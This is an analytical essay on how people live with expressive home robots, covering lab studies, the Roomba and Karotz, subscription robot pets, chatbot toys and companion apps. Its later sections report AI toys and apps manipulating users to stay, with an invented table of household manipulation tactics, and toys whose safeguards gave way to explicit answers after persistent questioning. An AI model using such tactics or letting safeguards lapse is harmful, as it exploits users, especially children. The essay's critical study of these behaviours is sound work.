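Photography is an especially hard case because the lamp's light is in its head. When the lamp turns its head back toward the photographer to signal attention, the light moves too, and several participants said they would rather it kept still while lighting something.

Music is the easiest case for expressive movement. The functional lamp had no need to move while a song played, so dancing didn't delay anything. But people were choosing between a dancing lamp and a motionless one, which makes the comparison a little lopsided. The result supports letting a lamp dance when its arm is otherwise idle, but it is weak evidence about a lamp that is busy.

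The water reminder is harder to classify. Hu and colleagues count it as a social task in their results, although earlier in the paper they list reminders among the functional ones. The expressive version also gave practical help by pushing the cup closer, and people may have liked it partly for that reason.

When the lamp fails to reach something, shaking its head could make the failure look like a refusal. The user can tell which it was from the spoken error message.

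These ratings don't show that the expressive lamp did its job better, because the researchers didn't measure how good the photographs were or how long people waited for the light.

### Two seconds, once a day or forty times

Suppose someone reads every evening, and their lamp tilts its head at the book for two seconds before lighting it. They would wait a total of 730 seconds a year, or about 12 minutes. Hardly anyone would mind that, and some people would look forward to the tilt.

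Suppose instead that the owner sells second-hand watches online and moves the lamp forty times a day to photograph them. The same tilt then takes 80 seconds a day, or just over eight hours a year. If the lamp takes four seconds to move, the tilt makes each adjustment 50% longer. One participant in Apple's study similarly said that the failed reach might be fine the first time but that the novelty would quickly fade.

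These seconds only matter if someone is waiting. A robot that wiggles its arms in an empty house wastes some battery and nobody's time.

A gesture can also save time. A glance towards the next watch shows the photographer where the arm is about to go, so they can keep their hand out of the way. If a collision takes a minute to sort out, a two-second glance before each move saves time overall if it prevents more than one collision in every thirty moves. By the fortieth watch, though, the photographer knows where the lamp is going, so the glance prevents fewer collisions and still takes two seconds. A designer could have the lamp look while it moves, which would add no time, or lower γ each time the lamp repeats a task.

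### A head among the yoghurts

*Relational Appliances* (Bickmore, Arjmand and Terzioglu, 2026) describes NOM (Nutrition Optimization Module), a human-sized robotic head with an animated face. It sits at eye level inside a refrigerator and recommends healthy snacks. People usually spend only a few seconds at the refrigerator.

The researchers chose NOM's face and voice after asking 136 people online, about equally split by gender, to rate 26 combinations. They picked the face rated most acceptable and a synthetic voice called Kai. They don't give the scores, so it's unclear how close the runners-up were. Rating a face on a screen is also different from seeing it in a refrigerator. When people later met NOM there, some called it "scary" or "skull-like" before it spoke, though most soon got used to it.

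The online test compared looks and voices but not manner. NOM's manner came from research on persuasion and from early trials, in which people often shut the door before NOM finished a long sentence. Earlier research found that people keep a refrigerator open for about seven seconds on average.

The researchers therefore wrote guidelines for very short conversations. The robot should greet the person briefly and recommend a food straight away, without hedging, explaining or being excessively polite. It should acknowledge the person's choice without judging it. It should invite them to chat only after that, and end with a short goodbye so they know the conversation is over. It should use nods and glances sparingly, for example by looking at the food it is recommending. This order suits people in a hurry, who get the recommendation first and can skip the chat.

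The team tested NOM with 21 people aged 20 to 36, nearly all students, in a laboratory set up as an apartment. The participants watched comedy clips for half an hour and were prompted on screen five times to fetch a snack. NOM recommended healthy snacks to 13 of them and told the other eight only facts and stories about refrigerators. A hidden assistant watched through cameras and triggered everything NOM said, so the test shows how people react to a robot that understands them perfectly.

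People followed NOM's recommendation 55% of the time, compared with the 21% expected by chance. They also chose faster, taking about 14 seconds instead of 21, and several said that NOM spared them the effort of deciding. They picked healthy snacks 73% of the time, compared with 56% for the comparison group, but with so few people the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Talking to NOM also interfered with the refrigerator's normal function. The door stayed open for about 45 seconds in both groups, compared with the usual seven. This is only a rough comparison, because the researchers didn't test a refrigerator without a robot. They also had to turn off the interior light so that people could see the face, and disable the open-door alarm. The head took up room, and one participant asked for a smaller one.

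### When a prompt turns into nagging

Participants didn't find NOM very annoying, giving it an average of 2.1 out of 7. They rated its persistence at 4.3, close to the middle of the scale. Of the 17 people whose answers the researchers report, 13 said they would like NOM in their own refrigerator. But each had heard it for only half an hour, whereas someone who fetched five snacks a day would hear about 1,800 recommendations a year.

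In interviews, some people said they enjoyed having the robot approve of their choices. Others felt mildly guilty, especially after choosing unhealthy snacks several times, or were uneasy about what NOM could see and remember. Several appreciated that it hadn't scolded them.

A recommendation becomes nagging when the person has already heard it and decided, and nothing has changed since. A refrigerator that suggests fruit once may help someone who is undecided, but suggesting it again while they are reaching for the chocolate is nagging. A warning that the milk goes off tomorrow isn't nagging, because it gives them new information.

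Comments are more likely to seem judgemental when they come after the choice. NOM told people neutrally whether they had followed its advice, but only after they had chosen a snack, too late to help them decide. Someone who hears such a comment five times in half an hour could easily feel that the refrigerator is rating their choices.

It also matters whose goal the robot is pursuing. People who cared less about healthy eating followed NOM's advice more often, which is encouraging for public health but means that NOM was most persuasive with the people who least shared its goal. Some of its arguments were also dubious. It called itself a "certified nutrition robot", although the paper mentions no certificate. It also claimed to have chilled the water especially for the person, even though a refrigerator chills everything inside it.

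Hu and colleagues conclude from Apple's study that expressive movement makes a robot's interruptions more acceptable. One participant said the lamp's water reminder might have been annoying without its playfulness, though another didn't want a robot to interrupt an exciting book or control their life. Greater acceptance would be useful for reminders to take heart medication, but it could also let a company get away with unnecessary reminders that still disrupt what people are doing.

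### An insistent robot and a selective one

*Understanding Engagement and Intrusiveness in Assistive Human-Robot Interaction Using Individual Traits* (Bo, Hriscu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a helpful robot should interrupt. In a simulated hospital storeroom, 32 people each played a nurse collecting items for a patient, once with an insistent robot and once with a selective one.

The insistent robot followed people around and offered help when they moved to a new spot or turned away. The selective robot offered help when people turned towards it or reached a point in the task where they were likely to need help. It also answered questions whichever way people were facing.

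Average engagement was almost the same, at 3.64 for the insistent robot and 3.57 for the selective one, but people rated the selective robot nearly a full point less intrusive on a five-point scale. A company that measured only engagement would have missed this difference. Bo and colleagues suggest that people were engaged mainly because the hospital task was new and interesting, which would explain why the robot's manner made so little difference to engagement.

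Although the selective robot was less intrusive, it was barely more popular: 15 people preferred it, 14 preferred the insistent one and three had no preference. Women were more likely than men to choose the selective robot, and people high in neuroticism found the robots more intrusive overall. For someone doing an unfamiliar job, a robot that keeps offering help may be reassuring even if it interrupts too much.

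According to Bo and colleagues, participants noticed how often and when the robot acted, and whether it needed to. The experiment can't show which of these mattered most, because the two robots differed in all three and in how closely they followed people.

The insistent robot also had a rule that comes close to strategic withholding. If someone spoke while facing away, the robot stored what they had said, asked them to look at it, and dealt with the request only after they had turned round. The rule may have had a practical purpose, such as making sure that the person was talking to the robot, and turning round takes only a moment. But a nurse reading a label would have to look up to get an answer, even though the robot had already recorded the question.

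### Different roles and an off switch

The studies of iCat and the vacuum cleaner suggested that how much conversation people want from a robot depends partly on its job. In *Robots should be seen and not heard…sometimes*, Letheren, Jetten and colleagues (2021) collected 953 responses to an online experiment about imagined household robots. The robots differed in how much they looked like people and in how much social contact they offered. Some worked while the owner was out, some worked nearby, and some worked nearby and chatted. People generally preferred a moderate to high level of social contact, but only some liked a robot more when it could hold a conversation.

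The interviews in *Towards Natural Language Environment* help explain this split. The 52 participants had played people and robots cleaning a virtual apartment together. Besides the participant who said that personality should not interfere with the task, one called social interaction with robots "exhausting". Another wanted to relax quietly after coming home tired, while the robot took care of everything. Even someone who enjoys a chatty robot at breakfast may want it quiet in the evening. Four participants liked the idea of a personality they could switch on and off.

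An off switch shouldn't remove every expressive behaviour, though. Participants said they trusted robots more when the robots acknowledged an order with a simple "Okay" or reported their progress, so a good quiet mode would keep these signals and drop the jokes.

The researchers suggest that a robot could instead adjust itself, becoming quieter as people respond to it less. Owners wouldn't have to change a setting, but their responses are hard to interpret, because people may stay silent when they are annoyed or just concentrating, and may answer only to be polite. A switch is cruder, but the owner can be sure what it does.

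They also suggest that a mopping robot could playfully tease people for spilling their coffee again. Someone whose hands shake might not find this funny, but would still need the floor mopped.

### Voxel and its perfectionism

Tuesday Labs, which makes Voxel, prioritized the robot's character. Its founder, Rosalind Shinkle, had worked at Boston Dynamics on how the Spot robot's arm handles objects, according to Y Combinator's *Tuesday makes delightful robots that tidy your home for you*. She hired former Pixar animators for Voxel. A reporter for Understanding Robots attended the robot's launch in New York, where the company explained how it had designed Voxel's character.

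Alonso Martinez, who spent 11 years at Pixar, said that the team began by choosing Voxel's main motive, a perfectionist drive to make spaces clean. Martinez then gave the robot curves to make it look friendly and a large forehead to make it look young. A core motive helps animators decide how a robot should behave in new situations. For example, a perfectionist might stop and stare at a sock on the floor. Perfectionism also suits Voxel's job, much as a systematic manner suited the Philips vacuum cleaner.

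Таралеж's *Робот за 20 000 долара ще търси изгубените ви вещи*, a Bulgarian article, reports that the team first creates the robot's movements in 3D animation software. An animated character can lean over as far as the animator likes, but a robot that copied it might fall over. Tuesday Labs therefore uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to get a higher score, to imitate the animators' movements, such as wiggling the arms or making eye contact. The training also accounts for gravity, sloping floors, knocks and the risk of tripping. Many robotics companies use the same method to imitate recordings of people walking.

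This kind of training teaches a robot to move like a character who can't bear mess, but not to clear the mess away. The company described Voxel's perfectionist drive as an instruction to the animators about how the robot should come across. Voxel would need separate training to pick up the sock, and the presenters at the launch didn't explain how they planned to provide it.

The company promises that by the time it delivers the first robots, Voxel will be able to return a room to a preset state while its owner is at work, say where it last saw a lost item, fetch things and look after plants. At the launch, Voxel walked around the stage, posed for photographs and charmed the audience, but Understanding Robots saw little if any useful work. The prototype is a modified Unitree G1, a widely used humanoid robot. T3's *I want this droid butler* adds that a human operator helps control it in some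 demonstrations. The company has not publicly shown how reliably Voxel can recognise and grasp different objects in a home, according to Таралеж, and handling objects in untidy homes is still unsolved across the industry.

Expression would help with only some of these jobs. Tidying while the owner is at work may be the most valuable of the four, but nobody would be there to see the arm wiggle. Fetching is more like the watch photographer's lamp, because someone is waiting, possibly many times a day. Noise could also be a problem. The reporter at the launch noticed a slightly annoying whirr, and the company is aiming for footsteps about as loud as those of an adult wearing shoes on a wooden floor, which would be hard to ignore during a phone call.

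Yanko Design's *Voxel the Robot Wants to Tidy Your Home Without Looking Human* (2026) reports that Tuesday Labs estimates Voxel's price at $20,000 and takes refundable $200 reservations. The company expects to begin deliveries in 2028 or later, and to redesign the hardware substantially before then. A customer who reserves a Voxel for how it looks and moves today may therefore receive a robot that looks or moves differently.

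Guests at the launch also received a 50-page book of etiquette for living with robots. It jokingly suggests that anyone who wants to please the robot should "drop a sock in the hallway", although owners would then be making work for a machine they bought to save them work.

When the reporter asked Martinez whether the company was doing things in the wrong order, he replied that character was a long-term bet. "Personality is not going to be solved in two years," he said. The company's hardware lead, Paul Vizzio, said in a promotional video that they wanted to use the most proven robotics technology and add character on top. This could make commercial sense. If every company can eventually buy a robot body that tidies well, people may choose between robots based on character, and Tuesday Labs will have had several years of practice designing it.

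The bet depends on someone getting the robot to tidy well, though, and a strong character could make poor tidying harder to forgive. Some participants in Apple's study disliked the lamp's gestures when they seemed to imply abilities it didn't have. One called the way it looked at notes fake because they thought its head had no camera. Voxel's perfectionism implies much more ability than a glance does. If a robot that acts like a perfectionist leaves a sock on the floor, it will seem to be pretending or refusing, whereas a plain robot would seem only to have missed it. Owners might forgive this at first because Voxel is charming, but nobody yet knows how they will feel about its arm wiggle after seeing it with a few hundred drink deliveries.

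## Roomba and Karotz: living with a home robot for months

No participant spent more than half an hour with the lamp, the refrigerator or the cardboard vacuum cleaner. The best evidence about months of ordinary use comes from studies of two older products, the Roomba and Karotz. People buy the Roomba to clean floors, and iRobot apparently never meant to give it a character. Karotz was a talking rabbit that researchers placed in Dutch homes to see whether people would keep interacting with it.

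### Twenty-one named robots and one Elvis

For *My Roomba Is Rambo*, Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007) interviewed 30 people in four countries who had owned a Roomba for ten months on average. Twenty-one had named their robot, and 18 felt that it had intentions, feelings or characteristics of its own. When asked who lived in the household, three people included the Roomba, with its name and age. One man thought one of his two Roombas was crazy and the other refined, although he knew they ran much the same software.

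Most of these owners saw personality in the robot's unpredictable route, and some even saw a spot it kept missing as part of its character. This is awkward for manufacturers, because making a Roomba clean more thoroughly might also make it seem to have less personality.

In an earlier ethnography of American households, Forlizzi and DiSalvo also found that people named their Roombas and described the robots' personalities. The robot changed how families cleaned and made cleaning more of a concern for everyone in the home.

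But Sung and colleagues used 760 messages on a Roomba forum to find owners who had already expressed strong ties to their robots, and they say their results may not hold for other owners. Everyone they interviewed still owned a Roomba, so the study could not show how many people give up on the robot.

In *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) gave a Roomba to each of nine households (30 people) around Lausanne, Switzerland, rather than choosing people for their devotion to one. They visited each household up to five times over about six months in 2011 and asked people to keep cleaning diaries. One woman named her robot Elvis, seemingly as a joke, and no one decorated theirs.

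Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference in naming rates, even though nine households is a small sample. One in nine is consistent with a true rate of up to about 48%, while 21 in 30 suggests a rate of at least 51%. The difference more likely comes from how the researchers found their participants. Fink and colleagues concluded that the social impact of a vacuum cleaning robot "seems to be overestimated", and that only children and one elderly woman treated it as a social being.

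### What was left after six months

By the end of the Swiss study, three of the nine households had made the Roomba part of their routine and couldn't imagine living without it. Four used it only now and then, and two had stopped. Fink and colleagues were surprised that so few adopted it, because they had recruited only people who were interested in having a robot. But three out of nine is consistent with a true adoption rate anywhere from about 7% to 70%, so the study is more useful for understanding how people gave up the robot than for estimating how many would.

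The occasional users all said they wouldn't buy a Roomba, but they all wanted to keep the one they had. A company that asked them only whether they would miss it would get a misleadingly positive answer.

Participants also rated the robot on several scales from 1 to 7. These are the averages for the 15 people who gave usable ratings throughout.

| | First try | Two weeks | Two months | Six months |
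|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Fun | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Usefulness | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Impact on the household | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

After six months, people found the robot about as easy to use and as fun as on the first day, but they no longer believed it would change much at home. An afternoon's test would have measured its usefulness and impact at their highest.

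Expectations were also a poor guide to who would adopt the robot. Before seeing it, the people who later adopted it had the lowest overall impression of it (4.5), and those who later rejected it had the highest (5.7). Fink and colleagues suggest that the first group was pleasantly surprised and the second disappointed. A company that chose its test households by enthusiasm would have favored people who later rejected the robot, though with so few people this pattern could be a coincidence.

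In the larger Karotz project, de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk placed 70 robots in homes for six months and asked people why they refused or abandoned them (*Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, 2017). Their companion paper, *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (2017), describes the robot and reports repeated interviews with 21 of the participants.

Karotz was 30 centimetres tall, with movable ears and a light in its belly. It was always connected to the internet and could read out the news and weather, play the radio and remind people to put out the rubbish. The researchers also set it to say random phrases to make it seem more alive. Some participants added greetings of their own, while others cut its social features to a minimum.

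All 21 people gave an interview before Karotz arrived and another on the day it came. The number interviewed then fell to 18 at two weeks, 17 at one month, 13 at two months and 7 at six months. Not everyone who dropped out had necessarily unplugged the rabbit, but the researchers say that people who rejected it had dropped out. The researchers had promised that participants who completed the questionnaires and interviews could keep their robot, but this apparently gave them little incentive to stay.

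In both projects the novelty had worn off after about two months. People may not have formed a habit by then, and de Graaf and colleagues treat the loss of novelty and the formation of a habit as separate processes. They cite research in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range from 18 days for drinking a daily glass of water to 254 for doing 50 push-ups after morning coffee. If a robot stops being interesting in week eight, before its owner has formed a habit of using it, the owner may stop using it.

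### Why people stopped

People described four problems in the interviews: the robot wasn't useful enough, it annoyed them, it didn't work properly, or they got bored with it. All four appear in the Karotz interviews, although some of the people who complained kept using the robot.

Most participants already owned something that did the same jobs as Karotz, which made it less useful to them. They compared it to a smartphone, a tablet, a media player and an alarm clock. One student said that asking the rabbit for the forecast was quicker than looking at her phone, but de Graaf and colleagues concede that most robots still offer less than the other devices people have at home. The Roomba had a clearer advantage over an ordinary vacuum cleaner, which someone has to push. Even so, six of the nine Swiss households didn't find it useful, because their homes seemed no cleaner or they weren't saving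 time.

The robots annoyed people mostly by making noise. A 31-year-old man who lived alone said Karotz had bothered him at night until he learned how to silence it. Months later, apparently the same man was still using its camera to check on his home from work. A Swiss couple tried running their Roomba downstairs while they slept, but it woke them, so they switched to running it when they went out. They later gave it up.

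The two robots had different technical problems. One woman hadn't managed to get a weather forecast from Karotz, and the rabbit spoke no Dutch. On the first day, people's errors came from inexperience, but after two weeks they came mostly from the robot not working well. The Roomba couldn't cross some door sills, and it got stuck or dropped dust when it moved from bare floor to carpet. In a few homes, the sockets were in the wrong place for its charger.

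Boredom matters much more for a robot whose job is to interact than for one that cleans. After six months, a student who had tried most of Karotz's programs said it was "more like a toy and at a certain point it becomes boring". The Roomba's novelty also wore off for the Swiss households that adopted it, and they came to see it as just another cleaning tool, but they kept running it every day.

De Graaf and colleagues conclude that a robot must be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over at first, and must do something they need if they are to keep using it. In the doctoral thesis *Living with robots*, de Graaf similarly found that people accept a social robot at home only if it is useful. The Swiss ratings are consistent with this. Adopters and rejecters differed significantly in how useful they found the Roomba (6.1 against 3.9) but not in how much fun they had with it (4.5 against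 3.9). Only 15 people rated the robot, however, so the study could have missed a real difference in fun.

Most of the seven people who still gave interviews about Karotz after six months said they valued its company more than its usefulness. This seems to contradict the previous point, but people who had wanted a useful device had probably dropped out by then.

### How average use can rise while people give up

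When the least interested people leave a study, the participants' average interest rises, even if no one who stays has become more interested. Suppose ten households each receive a robot that records how often someone uses it in a month.

| Households | Uses each, month 1 | Uses each, month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 keen | 20 | 16 |
| 2 moderate | 8 | 6 |
| 1 moderate, gives up | 8 | 0 |
| 5 light, give up | 2 | 0 |
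| **Households still using it** | **10** | **4** |
| **Total uses** | **74** | **44** |
| **Average per household still using it** | **7.4** | **11** |

Every household in this example uses the robot less in month 6 than in month 1. Six of the ten have stopped using it, and total use has fallen by about 40%. Yet average use among the remaining households has risen by almost half, so a company could truthfully report that its active users were more engaged than ever.

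Researchers can avoid this by keeping all ten original households in the calculation. Average use then falls from 7.4 to 4.4. They can also compare the four remaining households' use with their own month 1 average of 14.

The same caution applies to the emotional attachment people expressed to Karotz. Remarks about attachment made up 2% of the experiences that de Graaf and colleagues identified in the interviews at two months and 8% at six months. That is about 7 remarks from 13 people, then about 16 from 7 people, so the rise isn't just due to people leaving. Some of those who stayed seem to have grown fonder of the rabbit. One 24-year-old woman said, "He has become a part of our family". But the interviewers adapted some questions to each stage, which may have prompted more talk of attachment at six months.

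Usage counts can mislead even when nobody drops out. The Swiss diaries recorded 193 cleaning tasks with the Roomba and 65 with an ordinary vacuum cleaner, but these counts don't establish that the robot was the main cleaner. About a third of the Roomba runs with a recorded length lasted 15 minutes or less, because people tended to switch the robot off before it had finished. Some of those short runs may have dealt with a few crumbs under the table, and others may have ended because somebody couldn't stand the noise, but a count of starts doesn't distinguish between them.

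### Clearing the floor for the robot

*More work for Roomba?* (Coggins, 2022) argues that domestic robots change housework without reducing it. It draws on the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who found that earlier household machines had given women more to do. Washing machines, for example, made each load easier, but families came to expect clean clothes all week, so people did laundry more often. A Roomba likewise takes over the vacuuming but leaves its owner to clear the floor, free the robot when it gets stuck and clean what it misses.

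Twenty-seven of the 30 owners Sung and colleagues interviewed had altered their homes for their Roomba. Most of the changes were small, such as lifting cables off the floor, but one woman threw out a shaggy rug and another participant replaced a refrigerator so that the robot could get underneath. Most owners also cleaned the robot's brushes, bin and motors nearly every time they used it, which took about 15 minutes.

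Someone who used to vacuum twice a week for 25 minutes spent 50 minutes a week on it. If they run a Roomba four times a week and spend a quarter of an hour cleaning it after each run, they spend an hour, not counting any time spent moving chairs. But they get the floor vacuumed four times a week instead of twice, and they can choose a more convenient moment to clean the robot.

How much time a Roomba saves depends on how often its owner vacuumed before. A 40-year-old man in the Swiss study had vacuumed about once a month, when his phone reminded him. With the Roomba he vacuumed daily, and before each run he put the coffee table on the sofa and moved the chairs out of the way. If that took two minutes a day, it came to an hour a month, probably more than he had ever spent vacuuming. He was still delighted not to have to vacuum any more. His case is very close to Cowan's washing machine, although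 he did gain a much cleaner floor.

One of the two households that stopped using the Roomba had been vacuuming daily, although by the same arithmetic people who vacuum every day have the most time to save. Participants cared about more than time, and one believed that nobody, human or robot, could clean as well as she did.

Some of the extra work was work people had been meaning to do, so it would be unfair to count all of it against the robot. A mother of four bought covers for television cables that had long annoyed her. A 71-year-old woman finally moved stacks of magazines that had been in her living room for more than two years.

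The Swiss diaries only partly support Coggins. Ordinary vacuuming fell from 17% of people's cleaning tasks before the Roomba arrived to 8% after six months, so the robot may have replaced some of it. Fink and colleagues suspect that taking part in the study had made people vacuum more than usual at the start, which would exaggerate the fall. The diaries support Coggins more strongly on who does the work. Women did 75% of the ordinary vacuuming and 67% of the Roomba runs, and one mother said only she used the robot because her husband never vacuumed.

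The Roombas in these studies are old models, and newer ones may need rescuing less often. Owners can now schedule cleaning from a phone, as Coggins notes, but they still have to pick their clothes up off the floor first.

### Whether people forgive a robot they enjoy

Coggins also argues that owners may excuse a robot's failure to do housework because they enjoy having it around. The main evidence comes from interviews by Sung and colleagues, in which people felt sorry for a stuck Roomba instead of complaining about having to rescue it. Some enjoyed watching to see whether it would avoid the next obstacle. One woman, whose early Roomba didn't last, kept buying replacements.

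That woman is probably the clearest case of forgiveness in any of these studies. The other cases are harder to interpret, because the enthusiasts also reported less dust and pet hair and felt more comfortable inviting guests. They complained about having to clean the robot but still preferred that to vacuuming. Tolerating its faults because it seemed to make their homes cleaner looks more like a sensible trade than poor judgement caused by affection.

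Most of the Swiss households came to use the Roomba less, even though they found it just as much fun at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that enjoyment wasn't enough to excuse poor cleaning. The women, who did most of the cleaning, tended to judge it by the dirt it left behind. One pointed out that it couldn't see where the dirt was, then said, "It can't be smart!" Several households gave up after some disappointment instead of learning how to get better results.

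Owners might forgive more mistakes from a robot with a designed personality if they like its company. Coggins imagines a talking robot that orders flour when its owner asked for flowers, and then apologises in character. The Roomba could only beep, so its use in homes doesn't show whether owners would be more forgiving. Karotz could talk, but most of the people interviewed about it still stopped using it.

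The 71-year-old with the magazines most resembled the owner Coggins describes. She told Fink and colleagues that she felt attached to her Roomba. She talked to it, liked the sound of it working, and at first collected dust alongside it because she felt bad watching it work alone. Before a holiday, she rang the researchers to ask whether she should lend it to a neighbour in case it lacked attention. She got little practical use out of it and stopped running it after about three months, but she still wanted to keep it.

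## Talking toys and companion apps that discourage goodbyes

A company that sells a vacuum cleaner outright earns nothing more when an owner hardly uses it but keeps it out of affection, as the 71-year-old woman in the Swiss study did. If she had been paying a monthly fee, the company would have kept earning money for as long as her affection lasted. Some companies now sell home robots for a monthly fee or plan to, and some talking toys and companion apps already try to prolong the conversation when a user says goodbye.

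### A furry robot with a monthly fee

iRobot co-founder Colin Angle unveiled Familiar, a dog-sized, four-legged robot, in May 2026. It has a touch-sensitive coat, cameras and microphones. It understands speech but answers only with movements and animal-like sounds, and it does no chores. It is meant to keep people company and nudge them towards healthier habits. In Business Insider's *Roomba inventor Colin Angle made robots useful* (2026), Angle imagines it smacking an owner on the leg after 45 minutes of scrolling on the sofa.

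Familiar Machines & Magic described the unveiling of its robot, the Familiar, as a reveal, not a commercial launch. Colin Angle expects to sell the first Familiars in 2027 at a cost comparable to owning a dog, according to Crowe's *Inside Colin Angle's bid to build companion robots* (2026). He would not give a figure, but says in TechRadar's *'This is the robot I wanted to build forever'*, "If you can afford a pet, you can afford this."

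iRobot's founder has been clearer about how people will pay for his robot. Semafor's *iRobot founder faces Chinese market again*, based on an interview with him, reports that he plans to charge a lower upfront price plus a subscription. This makes the robot easier to afford and earns the company more in the long run.

Angle hasn't named a monthly fee, but IEEE Spectrum's *iRobot Founder Wants to Put a Robotic Familiar Into Your Home* (2026) puts the low end of keeping a cat at around $65 a month. If Familiar cost that much and 5% of the remaining owners cancelled each month, the average owner would pay for 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 months, or $1,300. Halving the cancellation rate to 2.5% would double that to 40 months, or $2,600. The company could achieve this by making the robot harder to part with, without making it more useful.

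Ira Renfrew, another of the company's founders, told Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*, that the company has "no business model that profits from your time and engagement". A subscription is consistent with the claim about time, because an owner pays the same however long they spend with the robot each day. But the company still benefits when owners become attached, since people rarely cancel something they are fond of.

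The founders also describe success differently. Renfrew says the honest measure is whether people end up more connected to their lives, however long they spend with the robot. Angle told IEEE Spectrum that if people don't find themselves petting Familiar and engaging with it, "then we haven't succeeded". A robot that gets its owner out for a walk could satisfy both founders, but they would disagree about one whose owner turns down a friend's invitation because it has curled up at their feet.

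According to Fox News' *Robot pets with AI could soon live with you*, the company says Familiar is meant to supplement people's lives, not replace people or animals. In Koetsier's *Roomba CEO’s new home robot*, Angle said the robot is meant to get people out to meet others, and that a relationship with its owner gives it more influence to do so. This may work, but the same influence could keep someone at home. Angle also said that Familiar learns which behaviours get a positive reaction. If a mournful look at the front door makes its owner sit down again for five minutes, the robot might learn to look mournful whenever its owner picks up the keys, although nobody asked for that.

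The company's creative director, Morgan Pope, told IEEE Spectrum that the team takes this risk seriously and wants to avoid unhealthy dependency. No one can tell whether the team has succeeded until people have lived with the robot. A useful test would be to ask owners how often they saw friends in the month before Familiar arrived, and again six months later.

A cheaper robot pet is already sold with a subscription. For *SwitchBot Kata Friends AI Pet Review*, Davis (2026) spent two weeks with the $700 bear-like robot on wheels. Davis found it charming but "utterly ruined by subscription-locked features", and had to discuss mortality with a tearful child. A parent in that position has to consider the child's distress as well as whether the software is worth the money.

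### Toys that discouraged leaving

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tests toys every year before the Christmas shopping season. For the group's report *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with built-in chatbots: a teddy bear called Kumma, a toy from Curio called Grok, a small robot called Robot MINI, and Miko 3, a robot with expressive eyes on a screen. Companies market such toys for children aged 3 to 12.

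The researchers talked to the toys themselves. They raised subjects such as matches, knives and sex, and also said they needed to go. Two of the four toys, including Miko 3, at times discouraged them from leaving.

Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews media and technology for families, found similar behaviour when it tested Miko 3 and two soft toys, Grem and Bondu, using accounts set to ages 6 to 13. It concluded that all three had features that create emotional attachment in young children. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports that when testers said "I think you're my best friend", toys agreed and told them how much they looked forward to their chats. Some toys also offer daily bonuses for playing with them, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blackburn.

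A sad goodbye isn't always manipulative. Puppets on children's television have long said they will miss their viewers, but then the programme ends. A toy with a chatbot can prolong the conversation by proposing one more game when a child says dinner is ready, and again if the child hesitates. A four-year-old who believes the toy has feelings may think that going to dinner is unkind.

The tests show that some toys on sale have discouraged goodbyes, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens or how it affects children. "At times" could mean one goodbye in three or one in thirty. The testers were adults and didn't measure whether a child would have stayed longer.

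Keeping a child talking may also expose them to sexual content. In the group's 2026 tests, two toys gave answers suitable for a child at first but sexually explicit ones later. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes, and the GoLabs AI Panda's after 30 to 40, according to KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. Turning the panda off and on again didn't reset it, because it remembered earlier conversations. Researchers had to question both toys persistently to get the explicit answers, and neither report describes these two as discouraging goodbyes. But a toy that did discourage goodbyes, and whose safeguards weakened in the same way, could keep a child talking until those safeguards failed.

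### What the makers changed

The best-known response to the 2025 tests concerned sex and matches, both of which the toy bear Kumma had discussed. A day after the report appeared, OpenAI, whose chatbot technology the bear used, suspended its maker, FoloToy. Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that FoloToy stopped selling Kumma but later put it back on sale. The company made changes after an internal safety audit, according to The National (2025).

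Miko told US senators in a letter that it offered parental tools for setting time limits. The Office of Senator Blackburn replied that, according to the consumer group's tests, these limits applied only to a companion phone app, so a child could keep playing with the robot. In 2026 the group retested Miko 3, along with Kumma and five other toys, and found that Miko 3 no longer discouraged people from leaving. Parents can also now switch off the robot's chatbot and keep the games and stories already stored on it.

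Letting parents opt out of the conversation while keeping the rest of the product is a good design for any machine with a personality. Miko also stopped its toy from discouraging goodbyes within about a year and still had a product to sell, which suggests that this behavior was never essential to the toy.

Some other toys still discourage goodbyes, though. Danny Katz, who runs the group's Colorado branch, said in Denver7's *Are AI toys safe for kids?* that it wasn't difficult to get some AI toys to act clingy and try to keep a child playing when the child wanted to leave, but he didn't say which ones. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed listings for the bunny and the panda, and consumer advocates want states to ban AI toys altogether, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons* (2026).

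Toy makers can also acquire these problems from the software they use. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* describes a separate March 2026 investigation by the same group, in which researchers built simulated teddy bear chatbots on three major platforms in under 15 minutes each, with little vetting. A company that builds a toy this quickly may not know how it will respond to a goodbye. Training a language model to win approval can make it clingy, even if no one at the toy company intended it.

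### Six ways to answer a goodbye

Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied farewells more systematically in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They collected 1,200 goodbyes from six popular companion apps, in which people chat with an invented friend or partner. The researchers told GPT-4o, a language model playing the human user, to chat naturally and then say it was leaving, and they recorded the app's reply.

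Coders read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six categories. The right-hand column of this table gives invented examples of how a household robot might do the same.

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | An invented household version |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the person is leaving too soon | A vacuum cleaner plays a falling note when its owner puts on a coat |
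| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the person will get by staying | A tidying robot says it has found the lost keys and will show where after a chat |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | A robot pet whimpers and lowers its head |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that demand an answer | A kitchen speaker asks where its owner is going and with whom |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the person had said nothing | A toy starts another story |
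| Restraint | Describes holding the person back, as part of a role play | A wheeled robot parks in the doorway |

The companion apps used at least one tactic to discourage goodbyes in about 37% of farewells. Flourish, a well-being app, used none, which shows that an app can hold emotional conversations without pressing users to stay.

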